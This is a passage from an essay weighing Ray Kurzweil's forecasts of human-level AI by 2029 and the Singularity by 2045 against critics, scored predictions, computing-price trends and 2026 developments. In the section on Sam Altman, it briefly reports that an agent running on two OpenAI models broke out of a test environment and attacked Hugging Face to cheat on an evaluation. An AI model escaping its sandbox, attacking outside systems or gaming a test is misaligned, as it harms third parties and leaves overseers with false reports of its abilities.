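AI developers didn't need to settle any of this, because they trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data without first scanning a brain or working out how one thinks. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* traces ChatGPT to neural network designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Those designs were loosely based on neurons, so Kurzweil can claim some credit for expecting ideas from biology to help. He had also predicted in 1999 that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. But modelling the brain region by region,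 which he thought would take until the 2020s, contributed little.

The complexity brake may still hold for neuroscience, but it didn't hold back AI, because developers could build a capable system without understanding it. Allen's focus on brains doesn't fully excuse his mistake, because he had also listed building AI from scratch as a possible route. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon came closer in *The Singularity Doesn’t Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He replied that people could simulate systems they didn't understand, though he expected them to do it with brain scans.

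The networks are also relevant to the genome argument. The code that defines and trains a network is short compared with the billions of numbers the network learns, much as the compact genome in Kurzweil's argument is small compared with an adult brain. But the network learns those numbers from text that people wrote over centuries, which is closer to Myers's point about information from outside.

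### Fast computers in a slow world

In a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, John Quiggin argued that rapid progress in computing hadn't spread very far beyond it. His copy of the book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, though he could have downloaded shelves of books in minutes. He also noted that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelling more slowly. He thought that nothing in recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill, and that nanotechnology was mostly hype.

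Kurzweil says his law doesn't cover everything. His 2010 essay mentions critics who note that razors have gone from one blade to two to four and ask where the eight-blade razors are. He answers that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology", but that medicine became one once scientists could sequence genes and design treatments on computers. Quiggin thought that advocates of the Singularity were too quick to assume that such changes would make the old limits irrelevant. Slow cars don't matter if people can upload their minds and travel at the speed of light, but uploading a mind then becomes the difficulty.

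Quiggin (2026) republished the review that October in *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the new subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He thought the review already contained the analysis needed for current arguments about AI and growth. He considers the most relevant part to be its discussion of whether demand for computing rises by more than its price falls. He found the review with the help of AI, which he describes as an "improved Google".

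AI progress since 2005 has weakened that subtitle more than it has weakened the review itself. The OpenAI model's solution of Erdős's geometry problem shows that machines already outdo experts in parts of mathematics. But most goods and treatments can't spread as quickly as a proof, which is available as soon as somebody posts it. Moderna's scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. The vaccine counts against Quiggin's low opinion of biotechnology, but its timetable supports his view that fast computing speeds up only part of the work.

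### The sixteen years after 2029

People who expect an intelligence explosion make the opposite complaint, that Kurzweil's timetable is too slow. They ask why machines that match people in 2029 would take until 2045 to transform the world. In the version that Eden and colleagues describe, each generation of AI designs the next one faster than it was itself designed. If the first redesign took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole series would finish within four years, by 2033.

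In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil replied to Kevin Kelly partly by arguing that growth stays smooth while its effects become transformative. One human-level machine in 2029 would change little, he argued, because the world already has billions of human-level people. The change would come when machine intelligence exceeds theirs by an enormous factor.

By Kurzweil's arithmetic, the computers made in a single year will match the computing capacity of all human brains by the early 2030s. If even a small share of them did research as well as people do, the number of researchers would multiply within a few years. Progress would then stay on his curve only if research became harder at just the rate needed to offset the extra effort. Kurzweil can reply that his curve already includes the help of computers, but he fitted it to a century in which people did nearly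 all the thinking.

Kelly and the writer Ramez Naam gave better reasons to expect a gap. Kelly has argued against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that greater intelligence alone could quickly rebuild the world. Experiments, factories and infrastructure take time however clever their designers are. Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing minds may grow faster than their intelligence. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence being designed, a machine twice as capable as the team that built it could design one only about 1.4 times as capable as that team, or 70 per cent as capable as itself. That result depends on the assumption that difficulty rises with the square, which nobody has measured, and it leaves out the option of running many copies of the machine for longer.

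These delays would make a sixteen-year gap more believable. But chip factories also take time to build, so the delays would make it harder to keep the computing power that $1,000 buys doubling every nine months, as Kurzweil's 2045 date requires.

### How good is his record?

Kurzweil often answers doubts about his method by pointing to his past predictions. In his 2010 essay he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, a total of 86 per cent. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or a couple of years, but AI for Good, a United Nations programme, later quoted him as saying that 86 per cent were correct "to the year".

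Kurzweil's assessments in his essay depend heavily on how the predictions are interpreted. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct, citing iPods worn on blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, partly by counting each core of a processor as a separate computer.

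In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) had other people score the predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, offered 105 statements in random order, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings.

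| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

The remaining ratings were "cannot decide". About half of all ratings for 2019 were plain "false", the lowest score. Five statements, mostly about realistic virtual reality, including a convincing sense of touch, got that score from every volunteer who rated them. The prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue got the best average score. Armstrong asked for ratings as of 2019 because the pandemic had just moved many lessons and meetings online, which would have made two false predictions look true.

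Some of the difference between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from how they counted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which he found only 108 predictions in the same book, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. When one failed prediction has several consequences, a scorer can count one mistake or several. Splitting sentences into separate predictions can also raise Kurzweil's score. One volunteer marked the prediction of intelligent roads false but had to mark the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, true. Kurzweil also interpreted words such as "common" more generously and gave himself extra time. The volunteers may have missed some existing products, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than forty percentage points.

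Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific, but nobody has a good way to calculate how many would come true by chance. It would be fairer to compare Kurzweil's predictions with those that other well-informed people made in 1999.

None of these scores is much evidence about the predictions for 2029 or 2045. Most of the statements concern products and habits ten or twenty years ahead, and many depend on the same few assumptions, so they aren't 147 independent tests. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. That would mildly support his prediction about the Turing test and give less support to the one about robots in the brain, but it is one reader's impression, and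 Armstrong didn't score the categories separately.

In Kurzweil's film, Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kurzweil loses a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He argues that his vision would still be "essentially correct" despite the four-year delay, because his critics had expected the test to take centuries longer or never to be passed.

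## The 2024 sequel and where its two dates stand in December 2026

*The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in June 2024 with both dates unchanged, but Kurzweil described the Singularity differently. In 2005 he had dated it to the year when newly made computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. In the sequel he introduces it as a change in people's minds. He predicts that nanotechnology will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to virtual neurons in the cloud, which will "extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045".

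Kurzweil had predicted a merger in the first book too, so the main change is to the threshold. He has also pushed back the step that makes the merger possible, from robots in the brain's capillaries by the late 2020s to a connection to the cloud in the 2030s. The artificial part of a person's mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes ten doublings, or about thirteen years at the sequel's rate of one every sixteen months. If people reached a thousandfold in about 2032, they would reach a millionfold in 2045.

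Kurzweil also seems to have lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's blog review, the sequel puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, down from 10¹⁶ in 2005. The new figure is the bottom of the range he gave in 2007. A hundredfold reduction equals between six and seven doublings, so at sixteen months per doubling, any milestone defined by the brain's computing capacity would arrive about nine years earlier.

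### Peril, and two reviewers

The chapter on peril has about twenty pages, compared with more than eighty in the chapter on how life is getting better. Kurzweil warns that biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as a devastating pandemic or a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. He writes that human survival is in question if people fail to manage these technologies, but he finds the ways to reduce the risks very promising.

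He was more relaxed in a radio interview that month, transcribed in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He wanted more guidelines for AI, modelled on those biologists had drawn up at Asilomar in California. He also thought companies' fear of being sued would make them careful, and said, without giving figures, that they put more effort into avoiding problems than into new developments.

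The New Republic's reviewer thought the chapters on social and economic disruption were the book's weakest. He objected that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of the governments and companies that would pay for the merger and could use it to entrench their power. For example, Kurzweil regrets that Meta stopped work on a device for translating brain waves into words, but seems little concerned about eavesdropping. The reviewer also found him overconfident about energy and cited a forecast that computing would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2026. That was far too high, at least for data centres, which used about 1.5 per cent in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. But the reviewer accepted that many of Kurzweil's long-range claims about computing power had "landed on dimes".

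The programmer also accepts the computing trend, but he doubts that the merger is possible. He writes that nobody knows how extensive a connection to the brain would have to be to double a person's mental capacity, and he suspects that even a doubling can't be achieved. This is a good objection to the sequel's new threshold, because renting a million brains' worth of computing doesn't make anyone think a million times better. Neuralink's implant, first placed in a person in 2024, picks up signals through 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons. The programmer's other main claim, that AI can't go beyond its training data, is much less plausible after the mathematics that AI produced in 2026.

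### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that, after inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". An 11,200-fold gain over the eighteen years to 2023 is about 13.4 doublings, or one every sixteen months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

This growth is very fast but behind the 2005 schedule. Even without speeding up, the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported then would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold by 2023, about 23 times the gain he found.

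The 2005 date depended on growth speeding up, which would make the line on a logarithmic chart bend upwards, but in the Science Friday interview Kurzweil called his line "absolutely straight". He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest point on his chart. That is one doubling every eighteen or nineteen months over the whole period, so growth since 2005 has been only slightly faster than the average. He also said the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money, which doesn't match the book's sixteen months.

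In 2023, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second (cps), or 135 billion per dollar. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was 10¹⁶ cps by around 2020, so the price of computation was still about 74 times too high three years later. The figure for an ordinary graphics card was similar. One 2023 model cost $270 and performed 21.4 trillion operations per second, or about 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000.

These units aren't quite the same. The card's figure counts arithmetic on numbers with decimal points, while Kurzweil's calculations per second combine several measures, and he has to estimate the speed of early machines on his chart from the number of instructions they carried out. As the programmer who reviewed the book points out, one instruction might take one tick of a computer's clock and another six. The last two points on the chart are Google AI chips, which customers can rent but not buy, so their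 prices are also partly estimates. Chips can do several times more operations with less precise numbers, and neural networks still work well with them. This could close part of the gap with the 2005 forecast, but probably not all of it.

If the brain needs only 10¹⁴ cps, however, $1,000 bought enough computing to match it in 2023. The milestone then came only about three years late, mostly because 10¹⁴ cps is lower than the original target.

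Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found a slower trend in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). Across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's chart instead follows the best price-performance available at each date and ends with specialised AI chips. Epoch's measure is better for ordinary graphics hardware, but it may understate progress on the chips that matter most for AI.

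The table projects Kurzweil's 2023 figure forward at several growth rates. The 2005 calculation depended on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ cps in 2045. The last column instead gives the price of 10²⁰ cps, which is a million times the lower estimate for one brain.

| Doubling time | What $1,000 buys in 2045 | When $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps | Price of 10²⁰ cps in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Kurzweil's rate for 2005) | 6 × 10²⁰ cps | about 2062 | about $180 |
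| 16 months (the sequel) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ cps | about 2076 | about $8,000 |
| 30 months (Epoch AI) | 6 × 10¹⁶ cps | about 2122 | about $1.7 million |

At the sequel's rate, price-performance improves about 93,000-fold between 2023 and 2045. Reaching the old threshold by then would take an improvement of about 740 billion-fold, or a doubling every six or seven months. Using the lower brain estimate for the whole of humanity lowers the target a hundredfold, but $1,000 would still not buy enough computation until about 2067. A tenfold increase in world spending would save only about four years.

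The new threshold is much easier to reach. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, enough hardware to extend one mind a millionfold would cost about as much in 2045 as a used car. So Kurzweil can keep the date on hardware grounds, but only by changing his definition of the Singularity and, it seems, lowering his estimate of the computing power a brain requires. At his earlier estimate of 10¹⁶ cps per brain, the hardware would cost about $800,000 a person.

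Recent AI progress has depended less on this curve than Kurzweil's argument suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations over the whole of training (not per second). Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account makes the 2029 date more plausible, since better algorithms can make up for slow hardware, but it also means a chart of computing prices can't have been enough to predict that date.

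### The Turing test and the Kapor bet

In 2002, Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules they agreed on, *A Wager on the Turing Test*, are much stricter than most versions of the test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

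The best-known recent result comes from a much easier test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

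This is a pass by the standard Alan Turing had in mind in 1950, when he wrote of five minutes of questioning. It doesn't settle the bet, because a judge with two hours can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and check whether it remembers. The judges in the study were students and people recruited online, and nearly a quarter of them picked ELIZA, which suggests that many weren't asking hard questions.

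By now the bet may also be a poor measure of intelligence. Kurzweil points out in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that to pass, a machine would have to hide much of its ability, since solving any maths problem instantly would show that it wasn't human. Companies have little reason to train a model to do this, and they usually want their assistants to say they are AI. Kapor could therefore win the bet in 2029 even if machines outperform him at most things.

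### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil also defines what he expects by 2029 more broadly, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He gave this definition in an email correcting the impression that he had changed his forecast. He had told the journalist Steven Levy that matching the best human poets might take longer, but he considers that a higher bar than AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published the email (Marcus, 2024), predicts that AGI in this sense won't arrive by 2029.

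AI has already far surpassed an educated person in mathematics. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on more than 370 outstanding problems, including some of the field's most famous conjectures. He adds that mathematicians may need months or years to understand the proofs.

The results are less impressive for ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3 per cent. This is the best result, but the model's work was still worse than the professional's on most projects.

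Neither result directly tests Kurzweil's definition. Most educated people couldn't produce an architect's drawings or a professional animation, so an AI could meet his definition while scoring below 100 per cent on the index. But the definition covers "any cognitive task", so an AI would fail it if it couldn't reliably do even one common kind of office work. The index rose very quickly in thirteen months, although the remaining projects may be the hardest.

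Other forecasters have moved closer to Kurzweil. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level AI was around 2060. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the consensus reached 2029 in May 2022 and later moved to as early as 2026. Kurzweil jokes that this put him among the people with slow timelines. One aggregate of forecasts in May 2026 had an 80 per cent interval from 2027 to 2043.

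These forecasts use different definitions, and Metaculus's early dates show how much a consensus can change. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind aligned his AGI timeline with Kurzweil's, according to the newsletter *TRACKING THE SINGULARITY*. The newsletter accompanies the *Moonshots* podcast, whose host, Peter Diamandis, co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so it is not a fully independent source on this point.

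### "We are in the singularity"

Several technology executives said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun, though they meant different things. Elon Musk said so in January and again in July, in a reply on his social network X to a post about recent AI advances. He did not define the term either time.

Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. They called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" and based their claim on economic evidence. Kahn reports that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and that the typical new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage. A separate analysis of US Census Bureau data found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, with little change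 in the number of larger ones. This is good evidence that AI helps people start businesses on their own, but it falls far short of showing that nobody can predict the future, and it has no bearing on whether humans will merge with machines.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. He used at least part of Vinge's meaning of the term, citing him for the idea that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up. The OpenAI papers fit that description fairly well, at least in mathematics. Hassabis was more cautious and put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

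In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the singularity as a gradual transformation in which people get used to each new ability. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said this didn't prove Altman right, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down.

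Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gentle version of the singularity with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's, but such a break fits Vinge's version better. Kurzweil told Kelly that he expects smooth growth, so he and Altman agree about how the change will unfold. They differ over what completes it, because Altman's version can begin without any change to people's brains.

By December, Altman was again placing the singularity in the future. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). This time he talked about models much smarter than people and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. That is close to Good's intelligence explosion, combined with Vinge's point about unpredictability. Altman wasn't confident that it would go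 well for people and said there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. He was noticeably more worried than Kurzweil had been in 2024, who relied largely on guidelines and companies' fear of liability.

### Kurzweil's latest position

None of these statements means that Kurzweil's Singularity has arrived, and he doesn't claim that it has. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which he said that robots the size of molecules would connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He also said that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI". The 2005 book described the same plan, but its robots were about seven microns across, thousands of times wider than a typical small molecule.

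Kurzweil repeated both dates on *Moonshots* in January 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying, "I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He expected systems in 2026 to remind people of AGI without convincing them, and thought that might change in 2027 or 2028. In the same conversation he defined the Singularity as a thousandfold increase in human intelligence, whereas in a lecture three months earlier he had said millionfold. He still gave the date as 2045, although at sixteen months per doubling, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold would take about thirteen years.

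He gave no dates in his most recent published remarks, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He was by then an adviser to Subsense, a company working to connect brains to computers. Asked about merging with AI, he said that people had already put language and purpose into a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are." If using such a machine counts as expanding one's mind, the merger has already started, and it will be much harder to judge in 2045 whether he was right.
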